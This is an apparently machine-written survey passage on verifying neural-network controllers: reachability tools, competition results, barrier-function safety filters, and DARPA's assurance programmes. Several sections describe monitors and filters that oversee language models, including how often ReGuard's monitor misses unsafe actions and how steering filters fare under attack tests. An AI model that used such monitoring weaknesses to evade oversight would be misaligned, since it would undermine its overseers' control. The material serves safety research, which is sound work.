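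### Ten steps of a simple loop

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and let a controller add a correction u at each step, so that the next state is x + u. The controller is a network with two ReLUs:

u = −0.5·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x)

The control input u equals −0.5x, where x is the vehicle's position relative to the centre. The vehicle starts somewhere between −1 and 1. Each step moves it to x + u = 0.5x, which halves its distance from the centre, so after ten steps it is within 0.5^10, or about 0.001, of the centre.

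Suppose an engineer runs a network verifier on the controller and uses interval arithmetic for the vehicle. The verifier correctly bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5, and the range grows by 50% at every step.

| Steps | Limit on x, keeping the link between x and u | Limit on x, treating them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
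| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The error comes from the addition, which allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, even though the network always outputs u = −0.5 when x = 1. A better network verifier would not help, because the bounds on u were already exact.

Cutting the starting range into pieces reduces the error. With 100 equal pieces, each piece still widens by a factor of 1.5 per step, but its midpoint moves halfway to zero. After ten steps, all the pieces lie within about 0.58 of zero. However, the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of state variables. Cutting the range of each of six variables into 100 would make a trillion pieces.

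### Verisig: a network as a hybrid system

Hybrid systems tools could already track sets of states through differential equations and switches, but they could not handle neural networks. Network verifiers could, but they were limited to piecewise linear formulas, which do not describe most machines. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) considered replacing the machine's equations with a ReLU network, as the LSNC-ReLU benchmark does, but objected that it was unclear how the replacement's properties would relate to those of the actual machine. They instead turned the neural network into a hybrid system.

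Their method relies on the fact that the logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, has a slope of σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time. Then g starts at 0.5 and follows the equation

dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g)

At t = 1, g equals σ(x). With x = 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A reachability tool that follows this equation for a set of inputs therefore computes the unit's outputs for that set.

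Each layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system, like the thermostat's "heater on". All the neurons in the layer evolve for one unit of artificial time. A switch then computes the weighted sums for the next layer and resets every g to 0.5. An existing tool, Flow\*, can analyse this system together with the machine's equations. It uses Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. In the lane example, with starting position x₀, the polynomial would be 0.5x₀ after one step and 0.25x₀ after two, which preserves the link between x and u.

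Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Researchers normally call it solved if the controller's average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position. They divided the positions into 13 ranges and proved this for 12, in 8 to 24 minutes each. In the remaining range they found a starting position with a reward of 88, a failure that an average would easily hide. They also proved that a quadrotor would stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path and so avoid the obstacles.

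They described this as the first verification of a closed-loop system with a deep network as its controller. That claim is doubtful, because Dutta and colleagues published *Learning and verification of feedback control systems using feedforward neural networks* in the same year.

### Polynomials, zonotopes and stars

Dutta's group developed Sherlock, which replaces the controller with a polynomial. It samples the network's outputs in the region the machine currently occupies, fits a polynomial to them, and bounds the error. Flow\* then works with the polynomial plus this error. ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials built from the network's values on a grid. It bounds the error using a limit on how quickly the network's output can change, so it works with many kinds of activation function. POLAR, from some of the same researchers, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer instead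 of fitting one polynomial to the whole network.

How a tool handles the errors matters as much as their size. Suppose the polynomial −0.5x differs from the lane controller by up to 0.01. If the tool gives each step's error its own symbol, the loop halves earlier errors at every step, and the bound after ten steps puts x within 0.021 of the centre. If the tool merges the errors into one plain interval, it loses track of the fact that x and u share them. The interval then grows by half at every step, and the bound after ten steps is about 1.13. POLAR keeps such errors symbolic for this reason.

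The tools differ mainly in how they describe sets on each side of the loop:

| Tool | Through the network | Through the machine's equations |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Differential equations, one mode per layer | Taylor models |
| Sherlock | Polynomial fitted to samples | Taylor models |
| ReachNN | Bernstein polynomial | Taylor models |
| POLAR | Taylor models, layer by layer | Taylor models |
| NNV | Star sets | CORA's methods |
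| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds from CROWN | Taylor models |

Some tools represent the set of possible states one way for the neural network and another way for the physical system. They have to convert between the two each time the controller acts, which can lose some of the dependence between the state and the control input. CORA avoids this by using one representation throughout, but the computation it needs grows with the number of state variables. JuliaReach and NNV often recover lost precision by splitting the set of starting states into smaller regions. For a simple pendulum, NNV used 1,400 regions.

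*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied the methods of α,β-CROWN to the whole control loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, first computes a box of possible states for each step, which discards the links between variables. If the boxes are too large, it combines several steps into one long formula, bounds that formula, and splits either the controller's units or the states at intermediate steps. CLIPPER produced usable sets for ten of 12 problems, compared with eight for CORA.

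CLIPPER still reports its results as upright boxes, which fit badly when a vehicle turns. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.4 times as wide, so eight such turns, with a new box drawn after each, would make the set 16 times as wide. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on their problems with turning vehicles. Other work reduces the number of steps over which each set is computed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, combines sets computed forwards from the start with sets computed backwards from the goal or the unsafe region.

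### The competition for neural controllers

Since 2019, researchers have compared these tools at ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" that publishes results without ranking the tools. The teams behind NNV, Sherlock and Verisig wrote the first report on neural controllers, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. The developers of ReachNN joined in 2020, JuliaReach in 2021, CORA and POLAR in 2022, and CROWN-Reach in 2024.

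*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how five tools were tried on 12 benchmarks. One of them, immrax, was new and tracks upper and lower limits on the state as if they were a single, larger system. NNV did not take part in 2026, which left CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The benchmarks stayed the same, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports almost unchanged results, except that JuliaReach was faster. The table gives some of the 2026 results, with times in seconds.

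| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | proved, 3 | proved, 3 | proved, 0.5 |
| Quadrotor: settle at a set altitude | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved |
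| Robot navigation, training on sets | proved, 2 | proved, 22 | proved, 8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | proved for fewer starts | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown |

The reports list no time-outs. "Unknown" usually means the computed set grew too large to prove anything, even if simulations looked fine. For the docking spacecraft, for example, CORA's computed set grew explosively although the simulated runs seemed stable.

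Training can make a neural network controller much faster to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first navigation controller but only 2 seconds to verify the second, whose designers had updated its weights using whole sets of states instead of single points.

Two benchmarks, the cart and spacecraft docking, remain open. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps in which errors can build up. CORA verified the cart only after shrinking each dimension of the starting set to 40%, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. In docking, the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty, because in its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even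 a slight overestimate of the reachable states violates the limit. JuliaReach could prove the property when the starting speeds were halved.

The network isn't always at fault for a violation. In VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. When the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove safety for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5.

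No network could have prevented those violations. In one case, the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up with a third of g, the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, the gap after two seconds is only 93 feet. With an initial descent rate of 25.5 feet per second, it is 99.5 feet. At 22.5 feet per second, safety does depend on how the pilot responds to the advice, and the case becomes unsafe if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

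Results can also change with the timing of the controller. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller reads the angle every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property, but immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a violation. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced the pendulum's smooth motion with discrete steps, sampled runs also violated the property. The network was the same each time, so a proof for one timing may not hold for another. Sasaki and colleagues mention attitude control as a second such disagreement, but they report in their table that immrax found a violation and in their text that it verified the benchmark.

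The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, whereas VNN-COMP includes networks with millions of parameters. The teams usually know every problem in advance. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, reran all four tools on the same hardware and found the results repeatable, but warn that developers can tune their settings to each benchmark. An outside user would probably rely on the defaults and get worse results. Another category of ARCH-COMP has begun to use secret benchmarks.

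### Controllers that see through a camera

All of these controllers take a few physical quantities as input. If a controller steers by camera instead, the tool has to account for every image the camera might produce from each position. No equation gives that set of images, so somebody has to build a model of what the world looks like.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues verified an image-based controller for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce realistic images, on pictures from a flight simulator. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers for everything else that varies, and outputs an image. They then joined it to the controller to form one network with 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels, which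 ordinary verifiers can handle.

The verification required heavy simplification. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, report that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels and in colour, while the verified system used 8 by 16 pixel greyscale images. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first image generator, which imitated a simulator, with a smaller network that imitated the generator. The proof therefore concerns a controller that receives images from the smaller network rather than from the simulator.

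Cai and colleagues then studied a car that must brake before an obstacle. They divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, but could not determine whether 38% of them were safe, even with small greyscale images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 of the cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of GPU time for a system with two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

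Most of the failures occur because the car doesn't have enough distance to stop. At full braking, the modelled car slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In about 32% of the range studied, no controller could stop the car in time. That share is close to the 35% of cells that failed.

It is less clear which methods made the difference. Bounding several steps together, which keeps the link between state and command, settled only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't know why. Working backwards from collisions settled 3,774. Keeping the link was decisive in the lane example, but it may matter less when a tool can work backwards from collisions and so has fewer steps to bound forwards.

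Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the GAN with a "world model" whose inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. A GAN's random inputs have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting a proof over a range of them covers. The world model reproduced unseen simulator images more faithfully than the GANs, with as little as 1/130 of their parameters. The proof lets the physical conditions change independently at every step, twenty times a second, which makes it stricter than necessary because real daylight changes more gradually.

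With this model and colour images, they settled over 80% of the cells, and nearly all the rest were still unanalysed. But they had replaced the controller's distance estimator with one that is easier to verify. The replacement's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. In ten GPU hours they could prove 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with the original.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for the model of the camera. They measured the model's accuracy as an average over simulated images, but a proof of safety depends on the worst case. If glare or a dirty lens produces an image outside the model's range, the proof does not apply to it.

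## How does control theory keep a learned controller safe?

Reachability tools follow a controller's outputs step by step, which gets harder as the network grows and the run gets longer. Control engineers also have an older approach, using certificates such as Lyapunov and barrier functions. They check a certificate for a single step, and it covers a run of any length. They can also turn a barrier function into a safety filter that works with any controller, so they don't have to analyse the network.

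### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and a filter

A Lyapunov function V gives each state x a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

V(0) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and V(next x) < V(x)

For the lane controller from the last section, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function, because each step halves V. This one check replaces the ten-step calculation and also shows that a vehicle starting within 1 of the centre stays within 1, since V never rises.

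Many machines only have to avoid certain states and needn't settle anywhere. A control barrier function h is zero or positive at the states an engineer accepts as safe and negative at the others. At every safe state, the machine must have some command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where the engineer chooses the positive number α. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large but only slowly near zero, so h never becomes negative.

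Let x be a vehicle's position, which must stay below 10, and let the command u be its speed. With h = 10 − x, h falls at the rate u. If α is 1, the condition becomes

u ≤ 10 − x

If the network's command is 5 when x = 8, the filter cuts it to 2. At x = 4, the same command would pass unchanged. The permitted speed is 1 at position 9 and 0.1 at position 9.9, so the vehicle gets ever closer to 10 without reaching it. A larger α makes the filter less restrictive. With α = 3, the limit at x = 8 would be 6, and the filter would not change the network's command of 5. When a command has several parts, such as steering and speed, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the network's.

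### Braking distance and the safe set

This filter assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that the command is an acceleration and the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. A vehicle at speed v then needs v²/2 metres to stop. At position 8 and speed 3, it needs 4.5 metres and has only 2. It hasn't yet broken the rule, but no controller can now prevent it from doing so. An action that breaks no rule now can make a later failure unavoidable, which Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

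Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a controller can still avoid failure. Let ℓ be the margin, the distance to failure, which is 10 − x here. The value function W is the smallest margin that would occur under the best possible controller:

W = max over controllers of (min over time of ℓ)

The safe set contains every state where W is at least zero. For the vehicle, the best controller brakes as hard as it can, so W = 10 − x − v²/2. At position 8 and speed 2, W is 0, so the vehicle can stop exactly at the limit. At speed 3, W is −2.5, so the vehicle passes the limit by 2.5 even under full braking. Most of the camera-guided car's failures in the last section began outside the safe set.

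A program can calculate W by working backwards from failure:

W(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of W(next x)}

The worst margin from now on, W, is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin that follows the best available command. In continuous time, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. If wind or another disturbance also affects the outcome, engineers assume the worst behaviour within stated limits. Exact methods store W on a grid of states, which is practical for only a few state variables. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate W, but the approximation may be wrong in some states.

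### Simplex, shielding and safe exploration

The limiter on NASA's F-15 handed control back to a conventional controller when the network's command stayed at its limit. Lui Sha had already described a general version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha meant it for any complicated software, whether or not it learned. A complicated controller runs the machine while a monitor watches the state, and a simple, well-understood controller takes over before the machine leaves the region from which it can recover. A Lyapunov function can describe that region. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

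In the braking example, the simple controller would brake fully, and it would take over when x + v²/2 was about to exceed 10. A weaker backup controller would need a larger safety zone and would take over more often.

Formal methods researchers developed a similar idea for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, a problem if its errors affect a real machine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, including Planet's author Rüdiger Ehlers, wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm then used the requirement and a simplified model of the environment, with finitely many states, to work out which actions would keep the requirement achievable whatever the environment did. The resulting shield either removes unsafe actions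 before the learner chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. It works during both training and use, provided that the model covers everything the real environment can do.

Often nobody has such a model at the start, a problem Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues addressed in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They began with a controller that was safe in a small region and a statistical model with error bars on its predictions. If V falls throughout a region even in the worst case the error bars allow, the learner can explore that region safely. It collects data where the model is least certain, which shrinks the error bars and expands the region. In simulation, their method improved a neural network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the error bars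 are right.

### Certificates that are neural networks

Finding V or h by hand is hard for a complicated machine. Researchers can train a network to serve as the certificate by penalising it at sampled states where it violates the conditions. A verifier then has to check the states between the samples.

The two-unit network from earlier sections, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), equals |x|, which is a Lyapunov function for the lane controller. To check this, an engineer joins the controller, the rule for the next state and two copies of the certificate V into one network whose output is V(x + u) − V(x). An ordinary network verifier can then look for an x where this output isn't negative. The output is −0.5|x|, so the only such point is the target, x = 0. In practice the engineer would exclude a small zone around the target, because the decrease there is so small that a verifier with even slightly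 loose bounds couldn't prove it.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the yearly verification competition covers this kind of question for a simulated drone with six state variables. In each instance, a verifier must check whether the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. According to Ladner and colleagues, the combined network has only 275 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as an ACAS Xu network. Even so, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 80 instances. Each proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12. The instances are probably hard because the region is large, whereas an image benchmark usually covers only tiny changes to one picture.

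The cersyve benchmark tests learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Over the whole permitted range of states, a certificate must reject every state that violates the safety constraint, and a system that starts in an accepted state must stay among accepted states. Each task has two certificates, one from after initial training and one from after further tuning. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. This split is consistent with every certificate failing before tuning and passing after it, but Ladner and colleagues do not report results separately for the two stages.

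### Safety filters for language models

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon, one of cersyve's designers, has also worked on safety filters for language models. That research draws heavily on the work of Bajcsy, of Carnegie Mellon, and Fisac, of Princeton, who proposed in 2024 that a conversation is a closed loop. The AI's output affects what the user does, and the user's reply becomes the next input. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl breaks no rule, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would make the chatbot specify a microwave-safe bowl.

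Bajcsy and Fisac's filter has a fallback policy that tries only to avoid failure, and a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still keep the user safe after a proposed action. If not, the filter replaces the action. They prove that if the system starts out safe under the fallback and the monitor's predictions are right, it stays safe whatever the AI proposes and whatever the user does within stated limits. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works.

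*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a filter, ReGuard, a one-billion-parameter language model trained to estimate W from text. In the paper's driving test, a model reads a description of a vehicle's position and the obstacles around it, then chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. A run fails if the vehicle hits something or leaves the road. The table shows the results when each system did all the steering.

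| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the exact position instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same approach, trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard had an advantage over the GPT models because it had trained in this simulator and they had not, and newer models may do much better. The comparison with the AI judge is more informative because it suggests that training on eventual collisions works better than training on opinions about the next move.

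ReGuard was better at steering than at monitoring. Its monitor flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard would have failed to recover, so Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee does not apply to the system.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a more conventional guardrail, which stops the model when the next action looks dangerous. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, which isn't possible in a moving car. Adding a good recovery policy barely increased the number of safe arrivals, because the guardrail had learned to recognise collisions one step ahead, when the vehicle was often already outside the safe set.

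In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five.

Other groups filter the text itself. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) count a response as a failure if a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets labels it offensive. Their state is the list of numbers that the model computes at its 20th layer for the latest token (a word or part of one). A small network predicts the worst score the response will reach. If the prediction is too low, the filter tries small random changes to the numbers and keeps the change with the best prediction.

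The monitor warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. On prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive responses, the filter made 54% to 85% of responses inoffensive, depending on which of five models it steered. Two earlier methods made 12% to 48% inoffensive.

False alarms were common, however. For Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of offensive responses but also flagged 25% of harmless ones. On one set of test prompts, about 14% of Llama 2's responses were offensive, so if the same error rates hold there, roughly three in five alarms would be false. Steering could also damage the text. It turned one response that had been about to describe a violent crime into a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

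*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns a barrier function from a model's internal numbers and applies the barrier condition at each token. It computes the correction directly from a formula, which makes steering 58 to 79 times faster than with SaP, a method that Karnik and Bansal had compared with theirs. In tests of ten kinds of attack on four model families, BarrierSteer substantially reduced the attacks' success. The training labels are crude because every token in a harmful response counts as unsafe, even in a harmless opening. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier matching the intended idea of safety.

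An ordinary barrier filter lets a system come as close to the limit as it likes, so a small error in h could be enough for a failure. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin ε by using a function such as

V = log(h/(h − ε))

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With a margin of 1 in the vehicle example, V is 0.7 at position 8 and 2.4 at position 8.9, and the filter keeps the vehicle below 9.

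Singh and colleagues' filter changes the first token, while a toxicity classifier scores the last one. The change affects the score only indirectly, much as brakes change a car's speed first and its position later, so the filter has to act early. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a toxicity classifier can serve as a barrier function in such an arrangement for almost every choice of the model's weights. The proof doesn't establish this for any particular model. Singh and colleagues, who build on a result of this kind, note that the exceptional weights may differ from one state to another, so someone has to check the actual weights across the states that matter. They tested their filter on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their proofs concern an idealised version without the random choice of words, and they state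 that the guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

### Does a language model have a state and a safe set?

An engineer can measure a car's position and speed and calculate its braking distance, but nobody has agreed on what a language model's state is or which states are safe. These methods may therefore not apply to language models at all.

Karnik and Bansal point out that a language model's stored calculations for all earlier tokens, together with its scores for the next one, are an exact state. This state grows with every token, so they replaced it with the numbers for the latest token alone. But the model also uses the stored calculations, so two conversations could have the same numbers for their latest token and continue differently. A theorem that assumes the current state determines the next one therefore holds only approximately.

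The safe set is harder to justify. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest defining failure using designers' rules, the AI's common sense, users' corrections and what the AI infers about a user's needs. As anecdotal evidence that an AI can have this common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation about making popcorn, and it identified that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. However, their filter avoids only states the AI recognises as possible failures. They concede that a chatbot may not detect when a remark has hurt someone, in which case the guarantee could hold even though the user was harmed.

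Pandya and colleagues reply that failure should be defined by outcomes rather than words. This works well for outcomes a program can measure, such as a collision or an overspent budget. It works best when a language model sends commands to a physical machine and a filter adjusts them before they take effect, as *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. The state and the safe set then describe the machine, and engineers can treat the language model like any other untrusted controller.

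For offensive text, the safe set is whatever a classifier accepts. Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to train their filter and to score it, so their success rates measure how well the filter satisfied the classifier, and people might judge the responses differently. Singh and colleagues use a smooth copy of the classifier and can allow for the copy's error. If the copy is off by at most 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves at least 0.07 on the original classifier. Nobody has a comparable figure for the difference between a classifier and human judgement.

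Even the outcome-based approach needs a simulator that reliably detects harm, and Pandya and colleagues say many uses of AI agents still lack one. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that these allow very rare but catastrophic failures.

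## Who paid for the research, and which regulators wanted it?

Much of the money came from agencies that wanted learned components in aircraft and vehicles but had no accepted way to approve them. DARPA funded the main American programme, Assured Autonomy, just after finishing a successful formal methods programme unrelated to neural networks.

### A helicopter that resisted hackers

DARPA launched High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) in 2012 to keep hackers out of drones and other vehicles (Bellamy 2016). One HACMS project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. Formal methods researchers from the University of Minnesota, the software company Galois and the Australian laboratory NICTA worked on it with two aviation companies, Rockwell Collins and Boeing. NICTA supplied seL4, a small operating system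 core that its researchers had proved correct.

Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes how the team rewrote only the security-critical code on its test vehicles, a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, and isolated the rest in separate partitions. The team proved only some properties of the vehicles, for example that they would act on authenticated messages and were protected against malformed or unauthorised ones.

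At the start of HACMS, a red team of friendly attackers could take over the vehicles remotely. They tried again at the end of the program, while the Little Bird was in flight with two test pilots aboard, and DARPA reports that they failed. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later tried and failed to break into the quadcopter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

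HACMS dealt with code that people had written, and with rules about messages and memory that an engineer could state exactly. A neural network that recognises obstacles has neither hand-written logic for the task nor exact rules to check it against. DARPA still reused the HACMS arrangement for learned components, pairing formal methods researchers with a vehicle maker and requiring them to demonstrate their work on a real machine.

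Many of the same people worked on both HACMS and Assured Autonomy. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, lists HRL Laboratories among the HACMS team's members, and HRL, Boeing, Minnesota and Collins all returned for Assured Autonomy. Darren Cofer of Collins was involved in much of the later work. According to a biography for the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer helped write DO-333, the supplement on using formal methods under DO-178C, and later joined the committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation.

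The university researchers often came from cyber-physical systems, the study of software and physical machines together, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had supported through a dedicated programme since about 2009. DARPA borrowed the field's name for its new subject, "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems".

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, six months after Reluplex appeared. It justified the programme mostly by the time and money that testing would take. Accidents are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to show that a driverless vehicle is safe by comparing its accident rate with that of human drivers. Slides by the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, cite a RAND Corporation estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation could reduce the mileage, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about unlikely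 disasters.

The programme had four parts. The first developed tools for designing and verifying learned systems, and the second developed monitors to watch them in operation. The third built "dynamic" safety cases, whose supporting evidence can change while the system runs. The fourth supplied the vehicles.

The safety cases depended on what DARPA called conditional evidence. For the fan network, a proof that the speed never exceeds 8 assumes that the room is within 2 degrees of its target. A monitor can check that assumption continuously. If an open window makes the room colder than that, the proof no longer counts as evidence, and the system has to rely on something else.

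Companies that supplied vehicles could not also win contracts to build the tools. They set the challenge problems for other teams to solve. DARPA gave bidders example targets and asked them to propose similar ones of their own.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the system that a tool can handle | 10 or more, without learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
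| Learned components | – | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

Meeting the last target would have left 10 to 100 physical trials. The first target was also very ambitious. The quadrotor in the 2026 competition for neural controllers has 12 state variables, and one of the three tools in the earlier table could not verify it.

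### Taxiing, driving and diving

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the programme's first phase, which lasted 18 months and ended with trials in the air, on land and under water.

Boeing's problem was to taxi a small test aircraft along the centre line of a runway, using a camera, while avoiding obstacles. The University of California, Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing a learned system against formal specifications when its surroundings are uncertain. The researchers also developed an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an abnormal input and chooses a safe response. In the live trial, the aircraft went around an obstacle and, when something obscured the camera, stopped until it was safe to continue.

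Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, ran its own demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system. The team simulated a defect in a learned component, and a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This approach closely resembles Lui Sha's Simplex architecture and works without any proof about the network's weights. DARPA says that formal models also provided assurance at design time, but in every event it describes from the live trial, a monitor detected a problem.

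HRL Laboratories worked with a US Army research centre on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL's researchers first searched for situations in which the AI would misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that those situations led to unsafe behaviour. On the vehicle, a learned component classified laser measurements as ground or obstacles. The team had computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model of the learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from the model. The monitor directly addresses the usual weakness of such proofs, because it can at least detect when the model no longer fits.

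Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. DARPA reports that the learned component greatly reduced the time and energy the mission needed, and combined what would normally be several missions into one. These are mainly gains in performance, and they are little evidence of whether the vehicle became safer.

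DARPA's account gives no failure rates or numbers of runs for any of the three vehicles and doesn't compare the results with the targets. Neema said important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world.

DARPA planned two more phases of 15 months each, ending in April 2022, to scale up the tools and cover more hazards. The results of these phases are much harder to judge. A DARPA synopsis from May 2022 still describes the programme's goals but doesn't state whether any tool reached 100 dimensions or how many physical trials the tools made unnecessary.

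The tools are easier to trace to the programme, because NNV came from Vanderbilt, Verisig from the University of Pennsylvania and much of Marabou from Stanford, all of which took part in it. Aircraft taxiing also became a standard research problem. Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford used it for their image-based controller, and it is the subject of the LinearizeNN benchmark in the yearly verification competition.

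Boeing also kept working on taxiing, the problem DARPA had used to test research tools. Boeing (2025) describes demonstrations in which engineers in a trailer sent digital commands to a Cessna while the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing tested its machine learning systems in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to work out what regulators should require.

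### From proofs about AI to AI that writes proofs

DARPA's next programme on the subject, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), changed the design of the system instead of only checking it afterwards. CSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes ANSR as combining learned networks with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. For instance, a network might recognise a pedestrian, and a written rule would then require the vehicle to stop. People can read and check the rule, but they still have to trust the network to recognise the pedestrian.

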